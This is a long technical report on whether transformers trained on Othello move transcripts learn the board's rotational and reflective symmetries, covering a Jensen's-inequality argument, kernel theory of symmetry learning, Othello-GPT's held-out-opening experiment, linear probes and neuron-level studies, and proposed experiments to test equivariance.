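There is a serious objection to all this. When the data are symmetric, an asymmetric model always has a higher expected loss than some equivariant model, and one can construct that equivariant model from it. Let G be the group of symmetries and |G| their number, which is four for Othello transcripts. Run the model on every transformed copy of the transcript, turn the predictions back and average them:

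q̄(a | x) = (1/|G|) Σ q(g·a | g·x)

The sum runs over all g in G. The averaged model q̄ is equivariant because transforming x and a only reorders the terms in the sum.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function. The function −ln is convex, so for every transcript and move

−ln q̄(a | x) ≤ (1/|G|) Σ −ln q(g·a | g·x)

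Averaging both sides over the data turns the left side into L(q̄). In symmetric data, x followed by a occurs exactly as often as g·x followed by g·a, so each term in the sum on the right averages to L(q), and so does the whole right side. Hence L(q̄) ≤ L(q), with equality only if q already gives each move in the data the same probability as the corresponding move in every other orientation.

This is an instance of a more general result. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that averaging over a group lowers the generalisation error for convex losses. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) also requires that transforming the prediction and the right answer together leave the loss unchanged. Next-token prediction meets both conditions, but some other kinds of prediction do not. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) gives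 a counterexample for models that output a direction instead of probabilities.

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) helps explain why averaging works. With symmetric data, the average of any function over an orbit is its expected value given the orbit but not the orientation. Averaging therefore removes the variation due to orientation alone, which in symmetric data carries no information about the answer.

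So training on symmetric data does favour equivariance. The question is by how much. No model can have a loss below the entropy of the data, which gives

L(q) − L(q̄) ≤ L(q) − H = average of D(p‖q)

where H is now the average entropy. The model can gain no more from symmetry than the divergence it still has, and as it improves, this upper limit goes to zero.

The benefit of removing an asymmetry also shrinks faster than the asymmetry. Suppose a model gives the actual next move a probability of 0.6 in one orientation and 0.4 in the other, and both orientations are equally common. Its average loss is 0.7136 nats. Averaging the two predictions would lower the loss to 0.6931, a reduction of about 0.02 nats. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the difference between them is ten times smaller, but the reduction is a hundred times smaller, about 0.0002 nats. Training can therefore leave small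 asymmetries in place for a long time, especially when changing the same weights in other ways would reduce the loss more.

The proof doesn't show that training can find the averaged model. That model runs the original network once for each symmetry, and a single network of the same size may be unable to reproduce the averaged outputs. Gradient descent also only makes small changes to the network's existing weights.

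The guarantee also doesn't cover the training loss on a finite set of games. Suppose a network has memorised a game and gives one of the game's moves a probability of 0.9, but gives the corresponding move only 0.2 in a mirrored copy that isn't in the training set. Averaging these two predictions gives 0.55, which raises the training loss on that move from 0.11 to 0.60 nats. Averaging could still lower the loss on new games. This matters more for the championship data, because 112,000 games are much easier to memorise than 20 million.

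If the data are not symmetric, the guarantee no longer holds. Averaging the calibrated model of Othello openings over the four symmetries gives the uniform prediction and raises the loss from 0.168 to 1.386 nats. Averaging can raise the loss even when the right answers are symmetric and only the frequencies are uneven. For example, a position might occur in one orientation 97% of the time and in three others 1% of the time each. A model that gives the right move a probability of 0.8 in the common orientation and 0.2 in the rare ones has an average loss of 0.26 nats. The averaged model gives the right move a probability of 0.35 in every orientation, for a loss of 1.05 nats. Lawrence and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear regression, where averaging a trained model's predictions can increase the error without limit even though the true function is invariant.

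Training on transformed copies of the data differs from averaging a finished model's outputs over the same transformations. In at least one regression setting, training on the copies always helps. It also helped in Othello, where Liskowski and colleagues' networks predicted the original human moves better after training on rotated and reflected positions.

### Nothing ties one corner to the others

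An architecture can make a network symmetric without any help from the loss, but the standard transformer's does not. In Othello-GPT, each of the 60 moves has its own embedding, a vector of 512 learned numbers that represents the move in the transcript. Each move also has its own 512 output weights, which turn the network's final activations into a score for that move. The four corners, A1, A8, H1 and H8, are words 1, 8, 53 and 60 of the vocabulary. Their embeddings start as unrelated random vectors, and nothing in the architecture links them. Training on a transcript that contains A1 but not H8 adjusts A1's embedding and gives no signal about how to adjust H8's.

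All moves pass through the same layers between the embeddings and the output, so these layers could learn to treat the corners alike. They would do so if one fixed matrix mapped every move's embedding to that of its rotated image, the output weights were related in the same way, and applying the matrix before any layer gave the same result as applying it after. A transformer can therefore represent an equivariant policy, but it has to learn weights that meet these conditions.

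Liskowski and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which the 64 squares of the board are shuffled at random, in the same way for every game. People would find the game almost impossible to follow, but the task would be exactly as hard as before for a generic learner that receives the squares as a list of variables. Their own convolutional networks, by contrast, applied the same small filters all over the board. This makes a network process a local pattern the same way wherever it appears, but doesn't make it do so when the pattern is rotated or reflected.

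*MetaOthello* (2026) ran an experiment of this type on transformers. It trained a model on both ordinary Othello and "Iago", the same game with its move tokens permuted, then compared the probes that read the board from the model's activations in each game. The cosine similarity between the two sets of probes was initially about 0.03, no better than chance. After the best rotation of one set onto the other (a rotation of activation space, not of the board), it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for a random baseline aligned in the same way. Applying the same rotation to the model's activations on ordinary Othello games, at any layer except the eighth, made the model predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

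A half turn of the board also permutes the move tokens, so this is some evidence that a transformer can learn matching structures for two labellings of a game without a built-in link between them. But the model was trained on both labellings, with Iago as a separate game. A half turn instead relabels moves within Othello, where the same tokens and weights have to serve both orientations.

The same difficulty arises when chess positions are written as text. Hu and colleagues point out that a transformer with no built-in symmetry may treat a FEN string and its transformed version as unrelated inputs.

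Transformers have a symmetry of their own that is easy to confuse with board symmetry, but it applies to the order of the moves rather than to the squares. Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, ignores where a token stands in the sequence, so designers usually add position encodings to mark each token's place. Without these encodings, and without the rule that a token can draw only on earlier ones, reordering the input would simply reorder the output. A half turn of the board changes the tokens themselves and keeps their order, so the transcript C5, C4 becomes F4, F5. Reordering the original transcript instead gives C4, C5, which is illegal because Black cannot open at C4. Removing the position encodings would not make the model treat C5 and F4 alike, since their embeddings would still be unrelated.

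The random starting values are not biased towards any orientation of the board. If the embeddings and output weights of all the moves start as independent draws from the same distributions, and the data are symmetric, then a training run is exactly as likely to produce a particular model as to produce the same model with every move relabelled by a half turn. The average prediction over all possible runs is therefore equivariant. But a single run produces only one of these models, which may play better after C5 than after F4, its half-turn image.

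## When a network extends a symmetry to orientations it has not seen

A network gives some prediction for every input, including orientations that are missing from its training data. If most of its training examples appear in every orientation and a few in only some, the network could in principle infer from the complete cases that orientation doesn't matter, and apply this to the incomplete ones. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ask when this happens. They compare the network to a child who has handled toys in every pose but has seen heavy furniture in only a few, and who may later have to recognise a piece of furniture from an unusual angle.

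Their answer is mostly negative, based on a theory of very wide networks and experiments with ordinary ones, both about classifying images. Experiments on other kinds of data have given more favourable results.

### Predictions as weighted sums

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression uses it to predict the label of a new input x from the training inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

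f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The weights αᵢ are the ones that make f reproduce every training label. They depend linearly on the labels, so the prediction is a linear combination of the training labels, with coefficients determined by similarity.

With suitably scaled weights, an infinitely wide neural network makes the same predictions as kernel regression. Each weight moves so little during training that the kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel, stays the same. The architecture determines this kernel, regardless of the data. So even if the training images show that rotation preserves the class, training can't increase the similarity the kernel assigns to an image and its rotated copy.

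### From rotations to a formula

Perin and Deny begin with two images, A and B, labelled +1 and −1, and rotate each through N equally spaced angles. These rotations form a cyclic group, meaning that one of them, repeated, produces all the others. Arrange the 2N images in a ring with A and B alternating, remove one image of A, and predict its label from the rest. The derivation then has four steps:

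1. Rotating two images together leaves their similarity unchanged. If the two orbits are also evenly interleaved, the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are on the ring. The kernel matrix K, which lists all the similarities, is then circulant: each row is the previous row shifted by one place.
2. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves around the ring, so a Fourier transform reduces K to 2N eigenvalues. Write λₖ for the eigenvalue of the wave with k cycles.
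3. The labels alternate between +1 and −1, which makes them exactly the fastest wave, the one with N cycles. An error at the missing image is a spike at a single place, and a spike contains all 2N waves in equal amounts.
4. Kernel regression gives the missing image the value that minimises yᵀK⁻¹y, where y lists all 2N labels. If that value is 1 − ε, the quantity to minimise is 2N/λ_N − 2ε/λ_N + ε²⟨1/λ⟩, where ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of the inverse eigenvalues.

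Setting the derivative to zero gives what Perin and Deny call the spectral error:

ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

The classifier's prediction depends on the sign of 1 − ε, so it is correct when ε is below 1. Moving the classes apart makes ε smaller by raising λ_N. Packing more rotations into each orbit also makes ε smaller, because it pushes some of the other eigenvalues towards zero, which raises the average in the denominator.

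Real digits are not evenly interleaved, so Perin and Deny average the entries of K along its diagonals to make it circulant. They admit that nothing justifies this in advance, and they check the results against exact kernel regression.

They also prove a more complicated formula for any finite group, which covers the eight symmetries of a square board. Othello transcripts require this formula too, because applying any of their three non-identity symmetries twice gives the identity, so no single symmetry generates the whole group.

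### An example with four images

The smallest case has a half turn as its only rotation. The ring is then A, B, A′, B′, where the prime marks the half-turned copy. Suppose every image has similarity 1 with itself, c with its own half turn, and b with both images of the other digit. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2b + c, 1 − c (twice) and 1 − 2b + c, and the last of these is λ_N. Now remove A and predict its label, which should be +1:

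| Case | b | c | Spectral error | Prediction for A | Prediction if B′ is removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A looks more like B than like A′ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 | −0.60 |
| The two digits look very different | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| A looks very much like A′ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | +0.57 | +0.60 |

The prediction is wrong in the first case and right in the other two, though only barely in the second. According to Perin and Deny, the network succeeds when the local structure of the data prevails over the structure that the symmetry induces, which means that the missing image must already look enough like the training images of its own class. The half turn that connects A to A′ has an influence only through c.

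The only evidence in the data that a half turn preserves the class is that B and B′ have the same label. The kernel makes little use of this evidence. As the last column shows, removing B′ improves the prediction for A in all three cases, because B′ contributes only as one more image with the wrong label.

Actual digits can easily be like the first case. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

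### Handwritten digits with one pose missing

Perin and Deny ran their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They rotated every image to eight orientations, 45 degrees apart, and removed the upright images of one digit, say 5, from the training data. They then trained a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers), a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, and repeated the procedure for each of the ten digits.

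All three networks did about as well on new images in the training poses as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Training on more angles did help, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly. The improvement was gradual, which Perin and Deny see as evidence against any mechanism for learning the symmetry, since a network that discovered it should improve suddenly.

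The test is harder than it looks because the training set contains no upright 5s. A network that can tell upright images from rotated ones lowers its training loss by ruling out 5 whenever the image is upright. Some of the failure may therefore come from the networks correctly learning this pattern, and not only from missing the symmetry.

The theory agrees well with the simpler experiments. On random pairs of digit images with eight rotations each, the spectral error closely followed the error of exact kernel regression for perceptrons with one hidden layer. The agreement was rougher for five hidden layers and for a perceptron of ordinary width trained in the usual way. With ten digits and 13 images of each, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained perceptron's did. Perin and Deny computed kernels only for perceptrons and convolutional networks, so for the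 vision transformer the only agreement is that accuracy also rises as the angles get closer together.

One type of convolutional network did much better. It averages its features over the whole image before classifying, which makes it exactly invariant to shifts, and its error on shifted digits was zero to numerical precision. This fits the theory, since a kernel that is constant over an orbit has eigenvalues of zero, and the denominator of ε becomes infinite. The network also had low errors on rotated digits, although it was not designed to be invariant to rotation. Perin and Deny can't fully explain this, but they suspect that an image and its rotated copy share enough local detail for the averaged features to match.

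Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their designers haven't built in. They acknowledge that their proof assumes a fixed kernel, whereas the kernels of real networks can change quickly early in training, and they cannot rule out that networks which learn new features also learn symmetries.

### Networks that do generalise

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, ran a similar experiment with rendered 3D objects and got a more favourable result. Each network learned to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, such as airplanes. During training, between 10 and 40 of them appeared in all orientations. The others turned freely about one axis but stayed within a range of at most 29 degrees about each of the other two. The network then had to recognise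 these partly seen objects in new orientations.

The networks got better at recognizing partly seen objects in unfamiliar orientations as the number of fully seen objects rose, even though the training set stayed at 200,000 images. Perin and Deny's kernel theory does not predict this improvement. Under that theory, adding fully seen airplanes should, if anything, hurt recognition, because in an unfamiliar orientation they are the nearby images with the wrong label. The result held for a vision transformer and several convolutional networks.

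The networks generalized only to orientations that look like a familiar view rotated within the plane of the picture. They failed when the new orientation showed other sides of the object. This is encouraging for board games, since rotating a board is a rotation within the plane.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that some units in the network respond to features that many objects share, and learn to respond to them in any orientation from the objects seen in every orientation. These units then help the network recognize an airplane that has the same features but was seen in only some orientations. They present supporting data from individual units but call the explanation a hypothesis. It requires the network to learn its features during training, which a network with a fixed kernel cannot do.

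*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) gives separate evidence that training can produce symmetric features, depending on the task. The filters of VGG-16, a convolutional network, were not symmetric before training. They became highly symmetric when the network learned to classify objects or scenes, but not when it learned to count heads. However, symmetric filters don't guarantee that a network's answers respect the symmetry.

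Transformers can also extend a symmetry to larger angles than they saw in training. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify objects given as sets of points in space. The training objects were rotated by less than 90 degrees and the test objects by 90 to 180. The transformers' invariance extended to the larger angles, and their accuracy was only slightly below that of PointNet, a network with special modules for aligning its input. The same happened when the correct output had to rotate with the object, as a move must rotate with the board. But every class had the same range of angles in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a transformer can transfer a symmetry from one class to another.

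The paper also proposes a mechanism. Before normalisation, the attention between two points x and y is proportional to xᵀBy, where B is a matrix that the network learns. If B is a multiple of the identity, this is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which doesn't change when both are rotated. Exact equality isn't necessary, and the trained transformers' attention patterns stayed nearly the same as the object turned.

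This mechanism requires the input to be coordinates, so that one matrix rotates every point of the object. A game transformer would first have to learn move embeddings that a single matrix could rotate in the same way.

Ordinary next-token training has no component for finding symmetries, but some other methods do. *LieAugmenter* (2025) learns transformations from the data and uses them for augmentation. The paper includes a test on rotated digits with unevenly represented orientations, which it describes as a harder setting for discovering a symmetry.

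### From images to game transcripts

If a game-playing transformer behaved like a fixed kernel, it would be less likely than the digit classifiers to extend a symmetry to orientations it had not seen. The digit classifiers succeeded once the angles were close enough together, but a board position has no intermediate rotations between it and its quarter turn.

Rotating a game also changes the tokens in its transcript. For example, a half turn changes the Othello transcript C5, C4 to F4, F5, which has no tokens in common with the original. Before training, nothing in the network makes it treat these two transcripts as more similar than any other two transcripts of different moves.

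Even a high similarity would not help a move predictor, because the correct reply rotates with the game. Perin and Deny's theory concerns invariance, as in digit classification, where a rotated 5 keeps its label, but predicting moves requires equivariance. For example, if the training data contain F5 as a reply to F4, rotating the game by 180 degrees makes this C4 as a reply to C5. Each move has its own output weights, so in a fixed-kernel model the training example would raise the score of F5 after C5, where F5 is illegal, and leave the score of C4 unchanged.

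A kernel model could use overlap between games. Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5 but kept the games where C5 comes later. Many of these share moves with the missing games, and some may reach the same positions. A network could therefore predict legal moves after a C5 opening fairly well without using any symmetry.

Unlike a fixed kernel, a transformer learns its features during training. The *MetaOthello* experiment showed that these features can line up across two labellings of Othello, though in a network that saw both in full. Cooper and colleagues' result suggests that features learned from complete cases can also work for incomplete ones if the two share parts. In Othello, the shared part could be the rule for trapping discs, which is the same in every direction. But a transformer that had learned this rule separately for each direction and each square would also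 play correctly after C5, again without having learned that the board can be turned.

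## Othello: legal moves after an opening is removed from training

Li and colleagues' experiment with the missing C5 opening is the closest the Othello literature comes to testing whether a transformer extends a symmetry to an orientation it has not seen. They ran it to find out whether the network was memorising games. The network still predicted legal moves, but one would expect that whether or not it had learned the board's symmetries.

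### Othello-GPT's error rates

Othello-GPT has eight layers, eight attention heads in each layer and about 25 million weights. Li and colleagues built in as few assumptions about the game as they could. They gave the model no board, no rules and no reward for winning, and represented the moves only as arbitrary labels.

The labels are arbitrary. *MetaOthello* trains a network only on Iago, its relabelled version of Othello, and scores it on a scale where 1 means perfect probabilities and 0 means guessing uniformly over all moves. The network scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 for a network trained on the usual labels.

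To measure how well Othello-GPT follows the rules, Li and colleagues checked after every move in each test game whether the network's most probable next move was legal.

| Training data | Illegal top choices |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.29% |
| About 112,000 championship games | 5.17% |
| 20 million synthetic games | 0.01% |
| 20 million synthetic games, none opening with C5 | 0.02% |

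The gap between championship and synthetic games probably comes more from the amount of data than the kind. The blog post *Large language models learn to represent the world* first suggested that the network was too small to learn both legality and good strategy, but its author later called this explanation a substantial error and pointed to the much larger synthetic training set. Other networks have also succeeded on synthetic games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) evaluated seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that they learn to play it.

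This measure is lenient because a typical position has about ten legal moves and the network needs to find only one. *From States to Dynamics* instead adds up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves, whether they land on an occupied square, capture nothing, or would be legal only for the other player. That probability stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. A network could therefore have an almost perfect score in the table and still be wrong about particular moves, which matters for a symmetry test.

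### What the missing opening rules out

For the last row of the table, Li and colleagues generated a new training set of the same size, with no games that open with C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree. They replaced only the training set, which implies that about a quarter of the 3.8 million test games still opened with C5.

Even before this change, Othello-GPT could hardly have memorised complete games, because the game tree is far too large. But it could have memorised common openings, since the first few moves of a test game often occur in the training data too. Removing C5 openings from training ruled this out for C5 games. The network's overall error rate was 0.02%, whereas it would have been about 23% if the network had done as badly on C5 games as an untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that memorising sequences cannot explain the network's performance.

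That conclusion seems right. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reaches it too, and adds that the network must have internalised some regularities in the rules, but doesn't specify which ones.

### The case for reading it as a symmetry result

Li and colleagues do not present the experiment as a test of symmetry, so what follows is this report's analysis of their design, not their finding.

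Othello's symmetries map the four openings onto one another, so the three images of every C5 game start with the other openings and remained available for training. An equivariant network would predict legal moves in a C5 game exactly as well as in its images, so removing the C5 games would not hurt it.

The published figures are too coarse to check even this. If the error rate on the other three openings stayed at 0.01%, an overall rate of 0.02% would mean a rate of 0.05% on C5 games, five times as high. But the rate could also have been 0.02% on all four openings, which would make the missing one no harder than the rest. Allowing for rounding, the rate on C5 games was at most 0.1%. A breakdown by opening would be easy to produce and would narrow the range.

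Even if the rates were equal, this would not show that the network had learned the symmetry, because it could have succeeded in at least two other ways by learning from the remaining games.

### Different move orders, same board

In a footnote, Li and colleagues acknowledge that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may include some board positions from the test games. They don't consider this a problem for their argument, because the network's input consists only of moves and they wanted to rule out memorisation of that input. The overlap is a bigger problem for interpreting the result as evidence that the network learned the board's symmetries.

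The overlap starts on the third move. If Black opens with C5, White replies C6 and Black plays D6, the resulting board is the same as after D6, C6, C5, a game that was available for training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) counts 54 positions that can arise after three moves, and working through the openings shows that 41 of them can arise without C5 as the first move. That is 76%, slightly more than the 75% expected without overlap.

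A network benefits from this only if it treats transcripts that lead to the same position as equivalent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this by comparing the predicted next moves after different openings that reach the same board. The championship-trained Othello-GPT failed on most pairs. The paper also made this network and the synthetic-trained one continue from moves they did not predict in the middle of a game. The synthetic-trained network then produced nearly perfect games, while the championship-trained one failed immediately. Both tests used the original networks, not the one trained without C5, but they suggest that a network trained on enough synthetic games can handle unfamiliar routes to a position well.

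Still, most positions that arise soon after a C5 opening are new to the network, so move order alone can't explain such a low error rate.

### The remaining games still teach every local rule

A move is legal if it traps at least one straight run of opposing discs. From A1, the run can go right, down or diagonally and contain one to six discs, which gives 18 patterns. The same count over all 60 playable squares gives 960. These patterns also determine which discs change colour, so a network that had learned all of them could track the board state and find every legal move.

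The board's eight symmetries group these 960 patterns into 128 orbits, so a network would have 128 things to learn if it used the symmetries fully and 960 if it ignored them. The network doesn't need this reduction, because 960 is not many for 25 million weights and the training set is large. Twenty million games contain about 1.2 billion moves, and each move uses at least one pattern, so there are over a million examples per pattern on average, though far fewer for the longest runs.

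All of the patterns remain in the training data after the C5 openings are removed. When Black opens with C5, the new disc traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5. The same capture happens on the third move of the game D6, C6, C5, which was available for training. Players also eventually fill C5 in most games, so the network learns an embedding for it and is trained on what follows from a disc there.

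White's first reply is even easier to predict. Whether Black opens with C5 or D6, the disc on D5 turns black and the other three centre discs stay as they were, so White has the same three legal replies. A network that confused C5 with D6 would therefore still predict the legal replies perfectly.

A network that had learned 960 separate patterns would therefore play legally after C5 for the same reason it does after D6. A network that used the symmetries would also play legally, so the experiment gives almost no evidence about which kind Othello-GPT is. Work on its individual neurons, covered in the next section, gives some reason to think it may have learned separate patterns.

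### A test that would tell the difference

Separating the two explanations would require removing a local pattern from the training data instead of an opening. The data would omit one capture pattern in one orientation but keep its rotated and reflected versions. The experiment would then test whether the network recognises the missing version.

Captures from a corner along an edge are a good candidate to withhold from training. There are eight versions, two at each corner, and the board's symmetries turn any one into any other. Suppose we withhold captures of every length from A1 along row A and keep the other seven versions.

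Doing this by deleting the games in which someone makes such a capture would be a mistake, because many of the remaining games would still contain positions where the capture was available and the player chose another move. Nobody ever takes A1 in these positions, so the network would minimise its loss by giving A1 a probability of zero. A failure would then show only that the network had learned its training data correctly. The missing upright digits in Perin and Deny's experiment raise the same difficulty. The C5 experiment avoids it because Othello-GPT never predicts the opening move, so training never penalises it for treating C5 as a possible opening.

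A better method is to cut each training game off just before the first move made from a position where the withheld capture is available. The training loss then includes no predictions from such positions. This shortens many games, so a comparison network should train on games cut to similar lengths without regard to whether the capture is available.

We would test the network on positions where A1 is legal only because of the withheld capture. We would measure the probability it gives A1 rather than its top choice, since a network that hadn't learned that A1 is legal could still pick another legal move. If moves in the training games are chosen uniformly from the legal ones and a position has n of them, A1 should get a probability of 1/n.

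A network might recognise the missing capture without rotating anything, by generalising from captures to the right from B1 and C1, the squares just below A1. A third network, trained with all eight versions withheld, is therefore needed as a further control and would reveal this.

| Captures withheld from training | Network that shares patterns between orientations | Network that shares patterns between neighbouring squares | Network that learns each pattern separately |
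|---|---|---|---|
| None | A1 recognised | A1 recognised | A1 recognised |
| From A1 along row A | A1 recognised | A1 recognised | A1 missed |
| All eight versions | A1 missed | A1 recognised | A1 missed |

Real networks would probably fall somewhere between these columns. The difference between the second and third rows would measure how much the network gains from seeing the same capture in other orientations, which the C5 experiment can't measure.

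A simpler test, which requires no retraining, would be to relabel the moves in the held-out transcripts as if the board had been rotated 180 degrees, then compare Othello-GPT's predictions on the original and rotated games. The informative cases are its mistakes. Its top choice is illegal 0.02% of the time, which amounts to roughly 45,000 errors over 3.8 million test games. Many of these errors should recur as the corresponding illegal move in the rotated game if the network applies the same learned rule in both orientations, but most should disappear if it learned each orientation separately.

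### The nearest existing experiments

No published study appears to have run either test on an Othello transformer. Nagar and Tan compared moves across orientations in tic-tac-toe, but their orbit-level split withholds every orientation of a test position, not just one as in the test above.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) come closer in *mOthello*, although their subject is multilingual language models. They wrote Othello games in several artificial "languages", each with its own token for every square. Changing the language, like rotating the board, relabels the moves without changing the structure of the game. They first trained networks on 460,000 games in two languages, all beginning with the same three moves, to leave the networks room to improve. They then trained the networks further on 102,000 games with varied openings, in only one of the languages, and checked whether legal-move accuracy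 also improved in the other.

Further training in one language tended to make predictions in the other worse, even when the networks represented the board in the same way for both. Hua and colleagues produced this shared representation by giving the languages a few tokens in common. With four common tokens, a probe trained on one language recovered the board from games in the other with 97% accuracy, compared with about 50% with none. Predictions in the other language improved only when the networks had been trained from the start to output predictions for both languages in a single common vocabulary.

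Ordinary Othello transcripts have nothing like that common vocabulary, since the correct reply in a rotated game is usually a different token. The *mOthello* result therefore makes it less likely that a network would apply a capture it had learned in one orientation to another, even if its internal representation of the board were symmetric. But the analogy is loose, because two languages have separate tokens for the same square, while a rotation uses the same 60 tokens for different squares. A diagonal reflection also leaves six playable squares in place, so their tokens stay the same, much like the tokens that the languages had in common.

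## Othello: whether the internal board representation is symmetric

Two networks can predict the same legal moves and still represent the board differently. One might have an internal representation that rotates when the game is rotated, while the other might have learned separate rules for each square that happen to give the right answer everywhere. We can't distinguish these cases using the experiment with the missing C5 opening, so we have to look at the activations.

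### A board symmetry as a map on activations

After each move of a transcript x, a layer of Othello-GPT produces a vector of 512 activations, h(x). The layer has representational equivariance under a board symmetry g if one fixed matrix R satisfies

h(g·x) = R h(x)

for every transcript x. For the half turn, the matrix that converts the activations after C5, C4 into those after F4, F5 must also work for every other game. Two half turns restore the game, so applying R twice must restore the activations.

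A network could track every square correctly using unrelated rules for different squares. For example, it might check A4 and C4 to decide whether the disc on B4 has changed colour, but use a different shortcut for G5, the half-turn image of B4. The finished boards would match after a half turn, but the partial results and mistakes would not, so no single matrix could satisfy the equation exactly.

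An approximate version of the equation is much easier to satisfy, even by accident. Suppose each of the 64 squares has three directions in activation space, one for each state it can be in, for a total of 192 directions in 512 dimensions. If none of them is a linear combination of the others, some matrix will map each square's directions to those of its half-turn image. But such a matrix also exists for any shuffle of the squares, so finding one for the half turn is almost no evidence that the representation is symmetric.

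A useful test therefore needs further conditions. One is that R be orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, so the angle between the directions for A1 and B2 would have to equal the angle between those for H8 and G7. Another is that the network should predict moves for the rotated game if we replace h(x) with R h(x) at some layer. This second condition is weak at the first layer, where R only has to rotate the moves, and also once the network has computed the full board, when R only has to rotate that board. It is most informative in between, where R has to map the intermediate results of computing the board to those for the rotated game.

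### How probes read the board

Li and colleagues, who built Othello-GPT, first read the board from its activations with non-linear probes, which were small neural networks. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player to move. For each square, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three states and picks the state with the largest sum. They trained a separate probe at each of eight depths in the network and tested it on 1,000 new games.

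| Probe | Second depth | Fourth depth | Seventh depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Linear: black, white, empty | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 88.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 35.1% | 35.5% | 34.4% |

Disc colours are harder for a linear probe to recover because a disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's. The colour depends on both whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum of those two facts can't give it.

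The network also uses these directions to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and added a direction to the activations at every layer to flip one disc in the network's board representation, from the opponent's to the player's or the reverse. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

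This coding is evidence of a symmetry between the two colours, not of one of the board's eight rotations and reflections. Othello's rules treat the colours alike, and the network uses the same directions whichever player is to move, so it doesn't need separate rules for Black and White. Next-token training can therefore produce a representation that exploits a symmetry of the rules, at least when every training game includes examples of both sides of that symmetry. Each game contains about thirty moves by each colour but shows the board in only one orientation.

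### What accurate probes leave open

The probe has separate weights for each square, and training fits them to the way the network encodes that square. If the network encodes the state of A1 along one direction and the state of H8 along an unrelated one, the probe will learn both. High accuracy on every square therefore shows only that the information is present and easy to read.

Averages can also hide large differences between squares. A network would average 99.5% accuracy over 64 squares if it were always right about 63 of them and right about the other only 68% of the time. That is surely not what happened in Othello-GPT, but the averages don't show whether symmetric squares have similar error rates. Even equal error rates wouldn't show that the network computes those squares in the same way.

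Yuan and Søgaard similarly object that probes do not reveal how a model arranges information globally. They compared the representations of different squares and found that, in two models, the square with the most similar representation to the predicted square was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models had learned some of the board's geometry, but the evidence comes from a few illustrated positions, and a representation can keep neighbouring squares together while being distorted differently in each corner.

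Othello-GPT does seem to compute whether a square is empty in the same way for all squares. A square is empty until its token appears in the transcript, and attention heads in the first layer broadcast which tokens have appeared. Nanda and colleagues compared what these heads write about each move with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. However, this mechanism doesn't use the board's geometry and would work equally well if the squares were shuffled at random, so it isn't evidence for or against rotational symmetry.

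A symmetric board representation would not guarantee symmetric moves either. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes arrives at the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first recover the whole board correctly, and this happens more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have simpler circuits for endgames, which a test of the board directions alone would miss.

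### Many local rules

The most detailed evidence on how Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves comes from its individual neurons. A 2024 study found a neuron in an early layer that shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule does not apply elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, because a disc on B4 or C4 may belong to the player about to move, in which case later layers correct the error.

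The same researchers looked for neurons that detect capture patterns, the lines of discs that make a move legal. They scored each neuron with F1, a measure that is high only if the neuron is active in nearly all positions with its patterns and in hardly any others. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for patterns that all make the same square legal. At this standard, neurons in three of the middle and later layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 possible patterns, which are the 960 counted earlier plus those for the four centre squares, where nobody can play. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

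Singh, Wen and colleagues automated this search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions could concern the state of any square, the last move or the discs that move had turned over. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

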